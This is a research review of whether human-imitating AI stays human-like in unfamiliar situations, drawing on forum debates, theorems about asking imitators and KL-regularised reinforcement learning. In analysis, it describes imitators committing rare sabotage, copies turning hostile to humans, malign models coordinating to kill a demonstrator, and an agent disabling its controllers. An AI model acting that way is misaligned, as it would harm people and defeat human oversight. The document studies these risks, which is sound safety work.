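# Whether an AI trained to predict human actions behaves like a human in unfamiliar situations, and whether this can be checked

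## The question and the ideas it rests on

Imitation learning builds a program that acts by copying people. A computer records what people see and do as they perform a task. A program is then trained to predict their next action from everything that came before, and it acts by carrying out its predictions. Language models begin in much the same way, by learning to predict text that people wrote. Imitation is attractive for AI safety because a good copy of a decent person should have that person's restraint as well as their skills. However, the copy may not behave as the person would in situations that the record does not contain.

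In the online discussion *Just Imitate Humans?*, the AI researcher Michael Cohen (2019) proposed putting a group of people in a house with a computer. They would be happy people who earnestly try to follow instructions. The computer would present pictures, videos and sound, and they would respond at the keyboard. Their typing would count as actions, and everything they received in between as observations. After enough rounds, a learning procedure would settle on the single most probable model of how the group acts, and the operators would freeze it. Many copies of the frozen model could then run, each much faster than a person. Cohen hoped that enough copies could keep anyone from building a dangerous artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with abilities as broad as a human's. Their jobs would include monitoring computers, writing code, phishing, making money and managing other copies.

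Wei Dai, a regular writer on AI safety, questioned Cohen at length in the comments, including about where the predictor would come from. Cohen argued that if a crude procedure with a lot of computing power and data can produce AGI, a similar procedure can produce an excellent predictor instead. Dai replied that the result might be too convoluted for people to understand, and asked how anyone could then know that it would "handle distributional shifts the same way that a human would". Cohen conceded that nobody should use the method if it amounts to stirring an "algorithm soup" until prediction appears, but had been imagining something more deliberate. Dai thought the soup described how image classifiers, language models and game-playing programs had been developed, and developers still make language models by that kind of search. Cohen called those systems somewhat messy, but less so than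 anything simulated evolution would produce.

Dai, who raised the question about unfamiliar situations, also saw promise in human imitations. In *Six AI Risk/Strategy Ideas*, a post from the same summer, Dai (2019) described them as a specific kind of predictor and found it very plausible that they are safer, or easier to make safe, than AIs that maximise some measure of utility.

### From a record to an actor

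A sequence predictor is a program that gives probabilities for the next item in a sequence, given all the earlier ones. The items can be words, temperatures or keystrokes. An imitator is a sequence predictor that is trained on someone's actions and run by carrying out the actions it predicts. The person or group whose actions it predicts is the demonstrator. The imitator's actions are usually drawn at random with the predicted probabilities, so if a household answers a certain request curtly one time in ten, a good imitator of that household also answers it curtly one time in ten. Cohen also sketched a version with many households, in which each observation includes the number of the household that received it. To make the imitator respond like household 2, an operator puts a 2 in front of the message.

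A policy is a function π(a | h) that gives the probability of each action a, given the history h of everything seen and done so far. Nobody can write down the demonstrator's policy, π_D, but a computer can evaluate the imitator's policy, π_I. A common training method therefore compares the two indirectly, using a record of what the demonstrator did. At each recorded step, the loss is −log π_I(a | h), where a is the action the demonstrator took after history h. The loss is about 0.1 if the imitator gave that action a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if it gave a probability of 0.01. Training adjusts the imitator until the total loss over the record is small.

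The total covers only recorded histories. Suppose two imitators make the same predictions on every recorded history but respond differently to a message that no household ever received. Their totals are identical, so the record can't be used to choose between them. How an imitator responds to the new message depends instead on the kinds of program the training procedure tends to produce, or on how similar the message is to older ones. Often the imitator still responds well. A person who has read a thousand polite requests for a spreadsheet can handle the next one, and a trained predictor usually can too.

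Dai tested the idea with a case in which the recorded conversations never mention childhood and someone asks the imitator about its own. In *Just Imitate Humans?* Cohen expected a good enough imitator to have childhood memories, which would be false because nobody had lived them. Dai asked what computation would invent them. Cohen did not know, and added that models which fail to invent plausible memories would lose probability in training to the extent that predicting the household's behaviour requires that ability. But predicting a record that never mentions childhood may require very little of it.

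Distributional shift is a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it encounters in use. Some shifts are mild, such as a new spreadsheet, but copies of people would face severe ones. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that a copy would have to make plans as something that can duplicate itself, thinks faster on more hardware and "can't get a hug". Dai added that copies running much faster than people will read far more than the people supplying the data can. Under one version of Cohen's scheme, in which real people keep stepping in, Dai argued that even a perfect imitator would therefore act like a programmer with amnesia who works from notes, and Cohen agreed.

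### What the search leaves behind

Today's predictors are produced by stochastic search, the automated, partly random adjustment of a program's parameters (its adjustable values) to improve a score. The usual form is gradient descent. The computer picks a few random examples, calculates which small change to each of a neural network's many parameters would improve the score on those examples, makes the changes, and repeats the process many times. Evolution is a cruder form of stochastic search, because changes arise without any calculation of which would help, and whatever reproduces persists.

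The learned algorithm is the procedure that a trained network carries out. People write the search that finds this procedure, but not the procedure itself. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* describes a popular picture of AGI development in which people run an outer algorithm such as gradient descent, and the inner algorithm it produces is the intelligent one, much as evolution produced the human brain. The essay argues that AGI is unlikely to arrive that way, but any trained network still involves both algorithms, and Dai's question is about the inner one.

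Engineers can say what a pocket calculator will do with any pair of twelve-digit numbers, even though nobody has tried every pair, because they know how its circuits carry a digit from one column to the next. The calculator is an understood model, meaning that its behaviour on new inputs follows from a known account of how it works. A neural network that has learned to add from examples may pass every test with three-digit numbers, but its makers may still have to try it on twelve-digit numbers to find out whether it can add them. Such a network is an opaque model, known mainly from the inputs on which someone has tried it. A model can be opaque without being secret, since its makers can print out every value in the network and still be unable to derive the next answer. Opacity comes in degrees, because researchers can work out some parts of a network without understanding the rest.

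Someone can understand how a search works without understanding what it found. In its ideal form, Cohen's proposal uses unlimited computation to compare every policy in a set that includes the demonstrator's true policy. Mathematicians can prove things about a predictor like that. Cohen said that a real system would need to use heuristics and approximations instead. A proof about the ideal predictor applies to the real one only to the extent that someone can show the approximation is good in the situation at hand.

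### A copy that finds out it is a copy

Cohen's list of jobs for the copies included managing other copies. In *Just Imitate Humans?*, Dai asked whether the managers would know that they were managing copies. If they did, they would probably infer that they were copies too. Such a manager might receive reports from four hundred subordinates who write in the manager's own style, time stamps showing an hour's work done in a second, and an instruction to delete half the team and restart it from a backup. None of the people whose actions were recorded ever had an experience like that. Dai said that Cohen's plan seemed to assume both that machine learning has solved distributional shift in some strong sense and that the people being imitated would not themselves "panic or do something weird or unsafe" in this situation.

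Cohen replied that such worries were pretty minor compared with the standard risks from AI, and that the question is what the real people do when they step in to pick the action, such as whether they wonder if they are real or try to take over the world. Cohen had said earlier in the exchange that if real people would begin to suspect, after some unusual observations, that they were running on a computer, the imitator would too. These comments establish what the imitator ought to do but not what computation would produce that behavior, and the record can hardly help. The operators could send the same messages to the people in the house, but those people have bodies and will have dinner that evening. Most of them would take the messages for a hoax or an exercise, so the computer would record them playing along.

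The phrase "as a human would" is ambiguous in the case where it matters. It could mean what a person in the house would type on reading these messages, or what that person would do if the messages were true and the person believed them. Cohen's definition refers to the household's policy, which suggests the first reading. An imitator that matched that policy perfectly might treat a true message as a game and delete half the team without hesitating. Cohen's later design returns control to real people when the predictor is unsure, which adds human judgement at that moment, but the person judging is still not a copy.

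### Three meanings of "human-like"

People can use quite different standards to judge whether an imitator stays human-like, and evidence that it meets one standard may be only weak evidence that it meets the others.

The strictest standard for behaviour is **the same probabilities**: π_I(a | h) stays close to π_D(a | h) on the histories that come up in use. This includes matching the demonstrator's typing errors and the effects of bad moods. Cohen described the copies in these terms. If their assumptions hold, theorems can establish this closeness for a predictor whose rule is known. For an opaque predictor, someone has to measure it, which requires a demonstrator who can also face the new situation. Experimenters can do this with a driver on a simulated road or a program they can query at will, and psychologists can give people and a model the same unfamiliar task, but nobody can make such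 a comparison for the copy that manages copies.

Safety researchers often care about a looser standard, **avoiding the disasters a person would avoid**. An imitator can meet this standard even if it writes oddly and forgets birthdays. It can also fail while matching its demonstrator on all but one action in a million, if the remaining action is sabotage. A fleet of such imitators taking a million actions a day would commit the sabotage on the first day or soon after. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, defend imitation by roughly this standard. They examine six published arguments that a sufficiently advanced imitator would threaten humanity with extinction, and explain why they think each goes wrong. Even if they are right about all six, an imitator could still behave in many unhuman ways that don't cause extinction. Watching language models at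 work, or testing them in staged emergencies, can show that they take actions that risk disaster. But finding none is weak evidence about actions too rare to show up in that many trials, or about emergencies nobody thought to stage. Theorems help more here, because a proof that the imitator stays close to the demonstrator also limits how often it does things the demonstrator almost never does.

Behaving like a human can also mean **acting for the same reasons**. Krueger (2019) argued in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* that training a flexible model on human decisions should yield a good approximation of the process behind them, including planning, but that we shouldn't expect an exact copy. For example, a person might plan only a limited number of steps ahead, while the model might plan without that limit. The two could then act identically on short tasks but very differently on a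 long one. A participant in the 2019 discussion made the same distinction, asking for a model of human thinking that is realistic and "not merely predictive".

Whether the imitator acts for the same reasons as a person matters because shared reasons would explain why good behaviour carries over to new situations. If it declines to delete its team because of the same considerations that would stop a person, there are some grounds for expecting it to decline in an unfamiliar setting too. There are much weaker grounds if it declines because refusals in its training data usually followed messages worded like this one. Behaviour alone is weak evidence of the imitator's reasons, since different processes can produce the same actions, though an experimenter can rule some of them out by varying one feature of a situation at a time. Researchers get more direct evidence by tracing how a network computes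 its output. Arguments about which algorithms training tends to favour also bear on the imitator's reasons, and they bear on its behaviour only through those reasons. These arguments can make one kind of algorithm seem more likely than another before anyone has built the system, but they cannot show which one a particular network contains.

### When the person is the weak point

All of this treats the demonstrator as the standard of safety. A perfect imitator is only as safe as its demonstrator would be in the same position, and people are not reliably safe. In *Just Imitate Humans?*, a participant called shminux wrote that humans are reasonably benign while they have little power over others, but that they quickly turn against other people in unusual cases, as do groups that gain power. shminux expected that copies made from people in harmless circumstances and then given great computing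 power would become a clique hostile to actual humans. Dai shared the concern about people in extreme or unusual circumstances and had written about it before under the name "human safety problems".

Cohen replied that the operators can choose well-adjusted people to copy, and doubted that everyone would end up dead, however strange things became for the copies. The operators would also control everything the copies observe, which would give them many ways to reward and punish the copies. Cohen was sure that seven billion copies, one to watch each person then alive, would be enough for the policing. Cohen compared governing the copies to holding together a power structure over a vast number of humans, and thought history suggested that this problem is solvable. Dai had not seen a very robust solution to it, and added that running such a structure could corrupt the values of the real people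 in charge.

Judging by the proposal itself, I think Dai has the stronger argument. The operators would choose the household for its good behaviour in a comfortable house, then rely on it in very different circumstances. This is distributional shift again, this time in the people. There is at least more evidence to use with people, since there is some evidence from history and psychology about how they behave under stress and in power. But comparing the imitator with the demonstrator can't reveal this kind of failure, because a copy that panics on learning the truth passes the test if the person would have panicked too.

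## Guarantees for an imitator whose workings are known

Even if the operators have found a demonstrator worth copying, it matters how far the imitator strays from that person once it acts by itself. Researchers can answer part of this question by proof if they know the rule by which the imitator learns and picks its actions.

### How small errors grow

An imitator's actions change what it sees next, so one mistake can lead to more. Researchers call this compounding error. When a driving program drifts a little towards the kerb, its next camera image is taken from too close to the kerb, and the recordings of careful driving it learned from contain few images like that. The program is therefore more likely to steer wrongly again, which takes it even further from the situations in those recordings.

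*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) gives a worst case for behaviour cloning, the simplest imitation training, which fits a model to recorded pairs of situation and action. If a task has T steps and the imitator's average error rate is ε in the situations the demonstrator gets into, the imitator may make as many as T²ε mistakes when it acts alone. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, that is 10 mistakes.

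The square comes from counting the steps twice, once in adding up the risk of a mistake and once in adding up the mistakes that follow. An error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps adds up to a risk of 0.1. In the worst case, all of that risk falls on the first step, and a single mistake leaves the imitator making mistakes for the rest of the task. One run in ten then goes wrong for all 100 steps, so the average is 10 mistakes per run. If the risk is spread evenly over the task, the average is about half that. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a sequence-prediction example by Kääriäinen whose formula gives about 4.7 mistakes with these numbers. The formula fits a sequence in which each item should repeat the one before, so one mistake makes every later item wrong until a second mistake happens to undo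 it.

Interactive training can do much better. In the method that Ross and colleagues call DAgger, the computer first trains an imitator on the demonstrator's own runs. It then lets the imitator act, records the situations that result, and has the demonstrator supply the right action for each. It adds these answers to the training data, retrains the imitator, and repeats the process. An imitator that errs at rate ε in the situations it brings about itself makes at most uTε extra mistakes, where u is the most mistakes that one wrong action can add to the total if the demonstrator takes over straight afterwards. If the demonstrator can recover immediately, u is about 1 and the bound is about 0.1. If a wrong action sends the car over a cliff, u can be as large as T, and the bound is 10 again. Comparing 10 with 0.1 also assumes that both imitators have the same ε, although being right 999 times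 in 1,000 may be harder in the messier situations that an imitator creates.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that plain behaviour cloning often needs less help than the T² bound suggests. They trained it with the −log π loss and assumed that the set of candidate policies includes the demonstrator's. If the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation, a candidate that departs from the demonstrator somewhere in a fraction p of episodes will match all n recorded episodes with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With a million such candidates and 10,000 episodes, the chance that any candidate with p above 0.002 matches them all is about 0.2 percent. This chance doesn't depend on the number of steps in an episode. A departure can spoil at most one whole episode, so the expected damage grows in proportion to T instead of T².

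Foster and colleagues also found that the quadratic growth returns if the imitator learns a separate policy for each step, and can return if the demonstrator acts partly at random, as people do. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer episodes did not make the imitator do worse. Results for small language models were much the same, with more exceptions. But the analysis assumes that new episodes begin like the recorded ones. It limits the errors caused by the imitator's own drift, and does not cover episodes that begin with something no demonstrator ever saw.

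Text predictors also drift away from their training data. *SequenceMatch* (Cundy and Ermon, 2023) considers a predictor that, at each word, has a small chance ε of picking one that makes the text unlike anything it was trained on. The probability that this does not happen in n words is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is about 37 percent for 1,000 words and ε = 0.001. Ordinary training ignores what the predictor does after such a word, so its behaviour there is "essentially undetermined". Cundy and Ermon gave the predictor a backspace key and a training objective that also counts text it has generated, and these changes improved its text.

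Steering angles and motor forces are harder to copy than words, because an imitator can never match a real number exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that the imitator's error can grow exponentially with the length of the task. For example, an error that grows by 10% at each step is nearly 14,000 times larger after 100 steps. Exponential growth can occur even when disturbances die out by themselves and the demonstrator's actions vary smoothly with the situation, if the imitator is equally smooth and learns only from demonstrations.

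The proof uses two systems, each with its own demonstrator, that nobody could distinguish using the record. Actions that stabilize one system destabilize the other. An imitator that did nothing would be safe in both, but it would copy either demonstrator poorly. In a simulation of such a system, doing nothing or acting at random gave larger errors than the trained imitators at first, but eventually gave smaller errors than all of them.

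Simchowitz and colleagues found that the imitator can avoid this problem by committing to several actions at a time, drawing its actions from a richer random distribution, or learning from demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of situations. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) develops remedies of this kind. But if the system is unstable, no method that learns only from recordings can avoid exponential growth in errors. An imitator of someone typing chooses among a finite set of keys, so the milder results for discrete actions apply. The serious gap in its guarantees is how it responds to unfamiliar messages.

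### An imitator that asks

Most of these guarantees also assume that the world restarts. A driving program can learn from its crashes only if it gets a new car after each one. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, give the example of a sales representative who deals with clients by email and cannot restart those relationships. They designed an imitator for a world that never restarts, with no limit on how the demonstrator's behaviour may change over time. Its training never ends, and at every step it can act or let the demonstrator choose.

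The imitator is Bayesian and keeps many candidate models of the demonstrator. Each model π starts with a prior weight w(π), and the prior weights add up to 1. The models could be all programs that run within some time limit, with shorter programs getting more prior weight. Whenever the demonstrator acts, the imitator multiplies each model's weight by the probability that the model gave to that action, then rescales the weights to add up to 1 again, which gives each model's posterior weight. Steps on which the imitator chose the action leave the weights unchanged, because they carry no new information about the demonstrator.

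The imitator then ranks the models by posterior weight and keeps a top set. A model is in this set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every model above it, where α is a small number that the operators choose. Suppose four models have weights of 0.6, 0.3, 0.08 and 0.02, and α is 0.05. The set includes the third model, because 0.08 is more than 0.05 × 0.98, but not the fourth, because 0.02 is less than 0.05 × 1. A smaller α keeps more models, but never more than 1/α.

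The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any model in the top set gives it. Suppose the top set has three models, which give action A probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4, and action B probabilities of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.6. The imitator does A with probability 0.3 and B with probability 0.5. With the remaining probability of 0.2, it asks the demonstrator to choose. If the third model is the true one, the demonstrator picks A with probability 0.4 when asked. The total probability of A is then 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.38, close to the demonstrator's 0.4.

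Disagreement between models prompts the imitator to ask a question. If all three gave A a probability of 0.5, the lowest values would add up to 1 and the imitator would never ask, even though the action is unpredictable. This is correct, because an imitator of a household that is sometimes curt has no reason to check each time.

Cohen's 2019 design used a different test for when to call in a person to act. The predictor averaged its models' predictions, weighted by their posterior probabilities, and called in a person if the expected information gain from that person's next action exceeded a set threshold. Suppose models with 99 percent of the weight give an act of sabotage zero probability, and one model with the other 1 percent gives it probability one. The expected gain is then about 0.08 bits. If the operators have set the threshold higher than that, the predictor acts without calling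 anyone in and commits the sabotage one time in a hundred. Under the 2022 rule, the imitator cannot choose the sabotage if any model in the top set gives it zero probability. If the model that predicts sabotage is also in the top set, the imitator is certain to call in a person. If it is outside the top set, it has no effect on what the imitator does.

### What the theorems bound

Everything depends on the demonstrator's true policy, π_D, being in the top set. Cohen and colleagues proved that it stays there at every step, forever, with probability at least

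1 − α / w(π_D).

If the true policy has a prior weight of one in a million and α is one in a billion, the probability that the policy ever drops out is at most one in a thousand. This is because, when the demonstrator's actions come from the true policy, Bayesian updating does not raise the inverse of that policy's posterior weight on average. The inverse starts at a million and would have to pass a billion for the policy to drop out. A positive quantity that does not rise on average has at most a one in a thousand chance of ever growing a thousandfold.

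Another theorem limits the asking. Let θₜ be the probability of asking at step t, and |A| the number of possible actions. Then

expected value of (θ₀³ + θ₁³ + θ₂³ + …) ≤ |A| · (24 / w(π_D) + 12) / α³.

The sum on the left covers infinitely many steps, so it can stay finite only if the probability of asking falls towards zero, though it may fall slowly. An imitator that asked with probability 1/√t at step t would satisfy a bound like this, because the cubes of these probabilities add up to about 2.6. It would ask about 2,000 questions in its first million steps and would never stop entirely. Asking becomes rarer because the imitator asks when its top models' predictions differ, and the answers then count against the models that predicted badly. The total error that models can make while staying in the top set is limited. The bound has a cube, where a simpler result would have a square, because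 the imitator learns only on the steps when it asks.

The result that matters most for safety says that unlikely events stay unlikely. While the true policy is in the top set, the imitator cannot choose any action by itself with a higher probability than the demonstrator would, because a minimum over the set is never larger than the true policy's value. Adding the cases in which the demonstrator chooses gives

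π_I(a | h) ≤ (1 + θ) · π_D(a | h).

Over a long run these factors of 1 + θ multiply, so a disaster that takes many steps could become much more likely than it would be with the demonstrator in charge. Let P_D(B) be the probability that a bad event B happens within t steps if the demonstrator acts throughout. Let x be the probability that it happens with the imitator running while the true policy stays in the top set, and let s stand for the right-hand side of the bound on asking. Then

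x ≤ P_D(B) · exp((t²s / x)^(1/3)).

The theorem comes from solving this inequality for x. As P_D(B) shrinks towards zero, the bound on x shrinks too, but far more slowly. Once B is extremely unlikely, squaring P_D(B) reduces the bound only to about an eighth of its value.

The general bounds are very weak. With two actions, a prior weight of one in a million and an α of one in a billion, the bound on asking is about 5 × 10³⁴. Since a cubed probability is at most 1, an imitator could ask at every step for 10³⁴ steps without exceeding the bound. Over a thousand steps, the bound on disasters falls below 1 only for events that the demonstrator would cause with a probability below about e to the power of minus 36 trillion. Because α has to be smaller than w(π_D), the bounds grow with the fourth power of 1/w(π_D), a dependence on the prior that Cohen and colleagues call disappointing. They suggest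 reducing this problem by having the demonstrator act alone at first. If about half of the surviving models predict wrongly at each step, the weight of the true policy nearly doubles each time and rises from one in a million to almost 1 in about twenty steps.

The inequality for single actions is more useful in practice than the theorem built on it. Suppose that, whatever has happened before, the demonstrator has at most a one in a billion chance of deleting the company's backups at any given step. The imitator's chance is then at most two in a billion per step, because θ is never more than 1. This bound holds however strange the history is, so an imitator of this kind might also be used to restrain a reward-seeking agent. The theorem is needed for harm that builds up through steps that each look innocent.

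The guarantees for the two designs also cover different errors. Both use KL divergence, an asymmetric measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Cohen's 2019 argument limited the divergence from the true policy to the predictor's average. If an imitator has a one-in-a-hundred chance of committing sabotage that the person it copies would never commit, that adds only about 0.015 bits to this divergence. Cohen and colleagues bound the divergence in the opposite direction, which is infinite in that example. Their imitator may fail to do some things the demonstrator would do, but it should not do things the demonstrator would never do.

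### A travel agency with three clients

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda also ran their imitator on a small invented problem. The demonstrator works for a travel agency with three clients. When a client wants a restaurant, she tells the restaurant team yes or no for each of four features: many vegetarian options, a Michelin star, unfamiliar local specialities and a look that suits Instagram. For each client and feature, she says yes with a probability of one third, two thirds or 1. These twelve unknown probabilities give 3¹², or 531,441, candidate models. A client quits once the recommendations make some other set of probabilities more than 100 times as likely as the right one. So a client who always insists on a Michelin star quits the first time it is missing.

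The imitator started out ignorant, with α set to 10⁻¹⁴. Over 20 runs with different random seeds, it averaged about 487 questions per run of 32,768 steps, and no client ever quit. On most steps no client made a request and every model predicted doing nothing. Clients made requests on about 12,300 steps, so the imitator asked for help on roughly 4 percent of the steps that called for a real decision.

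In one run, after 1,000 steps, the leading model gave one set of answers for the second client a probability of 0.22. Other models in the top set gave it between 0.11 and 0.44, so the imitator chose it unaided with a probability of 0.11, the lowest of these values. The theorem's bound for this problem, if all the models start with equal weight, is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, so real performance can be far better than the guarantee. However, the experimenters included the true demonstrator among the candidates, and the same three requests kept recurring. The asking rule worked as intended, but the run did not test the imitator on a new kind of request.

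### What has to be true

The proofs assume realizability, meaning that the true demonstrator is among the candidate models. Cohen and colleagues concede that this is often infeasible, because a computational model of a person will always differ somewhat from the person. They hope that a good approximation would be enough, but have not proved it. The assumption matters most in unfamiliar situations. Suppose every candidate model predicts that the person will treat a strange message as an exercise, while the real person would see that it is serious. The candidates may all fit the familiar part of the record very well, and because they agree about the strange message, the imitator acts without asking. Their agreement is good evidence of what the demonstrator would do only if one of the agreeing models is the demonstrator's own policy.

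Operators also have to pick α, ideally a few orders of magnitude below the true policy's prior weight, which they don't know. In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (michaelcohen, 2021), where Cohen posted the result, Koen Holtman described what happens if α is too large. In his example, ten billion models fit the record equally well and α is one in ten thousand. Only ten thousand models get into the top set, so the true policy has about one chance in a million of being there. If all ten thousand choose the same moment to kill the demonstrator, no model in the set disagrees. After that, the imitator's queries get no reply, which counts as the demonstrator doing nothing, and the imitator eventually learns to do nothing too. With α below one in ten billion, every model would be in the top set, and the true one's disagreement would have prevented the killing.

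The paper also requires a condition it calls fairness: neither the world nor the demonstrator reacts to who made a choice. Clients who would write differently to a machine break this condition, and a manager of copies might also break it if he or she knows they are copies.

The demonstrator must also stay on call for as long as the imitator runs. A fleet of imitators that took a million actions a day, and asked as often per action as the one at the travel agency, would send the people in the house about 15,000 questions a day. Waiting for an answer is much less safe for a car at a junction than for an assistant choosing a restaurant. In an emergency, all the imitators might ask at the same moment. In the online discussion, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano wondered whether it would be safe to wait in such a case, or whether every well-behaved system would stall at once. If the imitators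 were guarding against a dangerous AI, they could all stop when they were needed.

Finally, nobody can run this imitator on a realistic set of models. The travel agency problem has half a million candidates, which split into twelve separate settings. There are more than 10³⁰ programs of up to 100 bits, and a useful model of a person would be far longer than that. A time limit on the programs makes the imitator computable in principle but not practical. In 2019 Cohen argued that approximating the probability of asking would make a system less efficient but not unsafe. That is right if the approximation errs towards asking too often, but the imitator will ask too rarely if the approximation misses the only model whose prediction differs from the rest.

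### How many questions

Christiano's main objection in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* was that even an ideal reasoner imitating a fully predictable human might need to ask a hopelessly large number of questions. Suppose there are N hypotheses about the human, one true and the rest bad, and N decisions that could each end in catastrophe. On one decision, which nobody can identify in advance, all the bad hypotheses predict the same catastrophic action. On each of the others, a different bad hypothesis predicts a wrong action and the rest predict the right one. The imitator has to ask every time, because the one hypothesis that disagrees with the rest might be the true one. Most answers eliminate just one hypothesis, so with a thousand equally likely hypotheses it needs about a thousand questions. In general, the number of questions grows as one over the prior weight of the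 true hypothesis. Christiano thought the prior weight of a correct model of a human was probably less than 2 to the power of minus 10¹⁴.

Cohen accepted the arithmetic and admitted that the proven bound was even worse, but thought the case preposterously unrealistic. He argued that most wrong models make ordinary mistakes early on. If each answer eliminates half of the remaining weight, twenty questions are enough to find one hypothesis among a million. Christiano agreed that this would continue for a while, but pointed out that it ends once the only wrong models left are competent ones that will err deliberately and rarely. The guarantee would then depend less on the theorem than on an extra assumption about how models fail.

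Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, answered with an algorithm that treats the two phases separately. Here ε is an upper limit on the total prior weight of malign hypotheses, rather than an error rate, and δ is a lower limit on the prior weight of the true hypothesis. There are two possible actions, and each hypothesis predicts one of them with certainty. At each step the algorithm adds up the prior weight of the surviving hypotheses that predict each action. It takes the action with more weight if the lead is greater than ε or if no surviving hypothesis predicts the other action, and otherwise it asks the human. Malign hypotheses cannot produce such a lead by themselves, because their total weight is at most ε.

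While the surviving weight is much greater than ε, the algorithm makes a query only when the two sides have almost equal weight, so each answer removes about half of what is left. This can happen about log(1/ε) times. After that, each answer removes at least one hypothesis with a weight of at least δ, so at most about ε/δ more queries can follow. The total is of order log(1/ε) + ε/δ. If malign hypotheses have a combined weight of one in a thousand and the true hypothesis has a weight of one in a million, this comes to about 1,010 queries, compared with a million under Christiano's estimate.

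Christiano agreed that this settles the matter for Bayesian predictors and predictable humans. For humans who act partly at random, he expected the number of questions to rise to the order of ε²/δ², because a malign hypothesis could then cause harm through small shifts in probability. In the same example, that would again be a million questions. He also thought there was a significant probability that ε/δ was 2¹⁰⁰ or more. If models are a trillion bits long, a difference of only 100 bits between the simplest malign model and the simplest honest one would make the ratio that large. Cohen's best guess was that the honest model would be simpler. Kosoy's result is an improvement, but it gives the number of questions in terms of a ratio that nobody knows how to measure.

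### A single model cannot disagree with itself

Another of Christiano's replies applies more directly to the systems people build. He thought that searching for a neural network resembles searching for the single most probable hypothesis, and that efficient algorithms are likely to run one hypothesis most of the time. His reason was that running all the hypotheses that Kosoy's algorithm compares could multiply the compute needed for each prediction by ε/δ.

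For the asking rule, having only one hypothesis is a bigger problem than the resources required. If the top set contains one model, the lowest probability for each action is that model's own probability. These probabilities add up to 1, so the probability of asking is always zero. A single network that gives A and B even odds may be copying a person who wavers between them, or it may lack the information to predict the person's choice. Its output is the same in either case. Cohen's first proposal has this weakness because it uses many copies of one frozen model, which all share that model's mistakes.

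Evan Hubinger, who coined the term "inner alignment", raised the same difficulty. He argued that if gradient descent in effect finds the single most probable model, it is very hard to adapt it to find the top few. Kosoy suggested training several networks from different random starting points, or adding noise to the training. Another idea was to train a second network to make the opposite prediction and see how much harder it was to train. If the opposite prediction fits the record almost as easily, the original deserves little confidence.

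Cohen and colleagues describe a similar 2019 experiment by Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, in which an imitator handed control to the demonstrator when an ensemble of networks disagreed enough. The imitator proved more robust, but the environment restarted, so the ensemble had to catch common mistakes and did not need to catch every rare one.

Hubinger doubted that a population of networks would be varied enough, because networks from the same training process tend to behave alike, and more so as they get larger. Vlad Mikulik, another participant, worried that all the top models might make the same errors, either by coordinating or because of how the system approximates the posterior. For example, five networks trained on the same household's typing could all mistake a real emergency for an exercise, and nothing in their outputs would trigger a question. Cohen agreed that an ensemble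 of neural networks may have correlated errors, and claimed only a theoretical solution, for idealised Bayesian reasoning.

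## What a predictor does when the situation is new

Similar networks in an ensemble can all make the same wrong prediction about an unfamiliar situation. An ideal Bayesian imitator, however, has such varied candidate models that their predictions always differ when a situation has no precedent, so it must assign some probability to actions the demonstrator would never take.

The clearest case is Solomonoff induction, an idealised form of Bayesian prediction that needs unlimited computing power. Its candidate models are all possible programs, and each extra bit of length halves a program's prior weight. Suppose one program predicts the people in Cohen's house very well. A second program runs the first one until a message arrives with the date 2040, and from then on predicts that the household will type only the letter Z. No message has that date yet, so both programs have given every recorded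 keystroke the same probability, and Bayesian updating has multiplied their weights by the same factor. If the extra instruction takes 20 bits, the second program started with about a millionth of the first one's weight, and no amount of data from before 2040 will change that ratio.

There is a program like this for every event that has not happened yet and every rule that might apply afterwards. The imitator would be wrong to discard them all, because people do change abruptly when something new happens. A household that has answered every message for years will stop typing the first time the fire alarm goes off. A predictor that ruled out sudden switches would assign high probability to the typing continuing. The imitator cannot determine from the record which switches are real, so it assigns some probability to all of them, and more to those that take fewer bits to describe.

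### What a simple surprise allows

In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) formalised this observation as a theorem about reinforcement learning, which adjusts a program so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. Developers who train a language model this way often penalise its KL divergence from the base model, the version that has only learned to predict text. They hope this will keep the model's behaviour close to the ordinary habits of the people who wrote the text. The penalty is common but not universal. Lambert shows a training run that went well with it set to zero.

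Suppose an observer watches a series of actions and does not know whether the agent or the imitator is choosing them. If it is the agent, the divergence is the average evidence, in bits, that the actions provide for that answer. Each bit doubles the odds that the agent is choosing. The theorem concerns the total divergence over the rest of the agent's life, for whatever observations make that total largest.

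Let E be an event that has just happened for the first time, h the history so far, ξ the imitator, and U a measure of success such as total reward. Write K(x) for the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies x. Then for any level of success v below the best achievable, there is a policy π that does better than v and satisfies

KL(π || ξ) < K(E) + K(U) + K(v · ξ(h)) + d bits.

The constant d covers the code for searching through plans, applying Bayes' rule and checking a few conditions. Adding up rewards takes very little code, so K(U) is small too. The bound is therefore low whenever the new event is easy to describe.

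To prove it, let Δ be the right-hand side. Any program in the imitator's collection can be altered by adding instructions that check whether E has happened and, if it has, search for a policy that scores above v and follow it. These instructions take at most Δ bits, so the altered program has at least 2^(−Δ) times the prior weight of the original. Because E is new, the two programs have made identical predictions until now, and the ratio of their weights has not changed. The original weights add up to 1, so if every program is altered this way, the altered programs together hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight. They all predict that π will choose the actions after E. The imitator therefore gives any series of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that π gives it. However long the observer watches, the actions provide at most Δ bits of evidence that π is choosing them rather than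 the imitator.

The bound does not depend on what the demonstrator is like. If the surest way to get a high reward is to disable the people who control it, π may do that, even though nobody in the record would.

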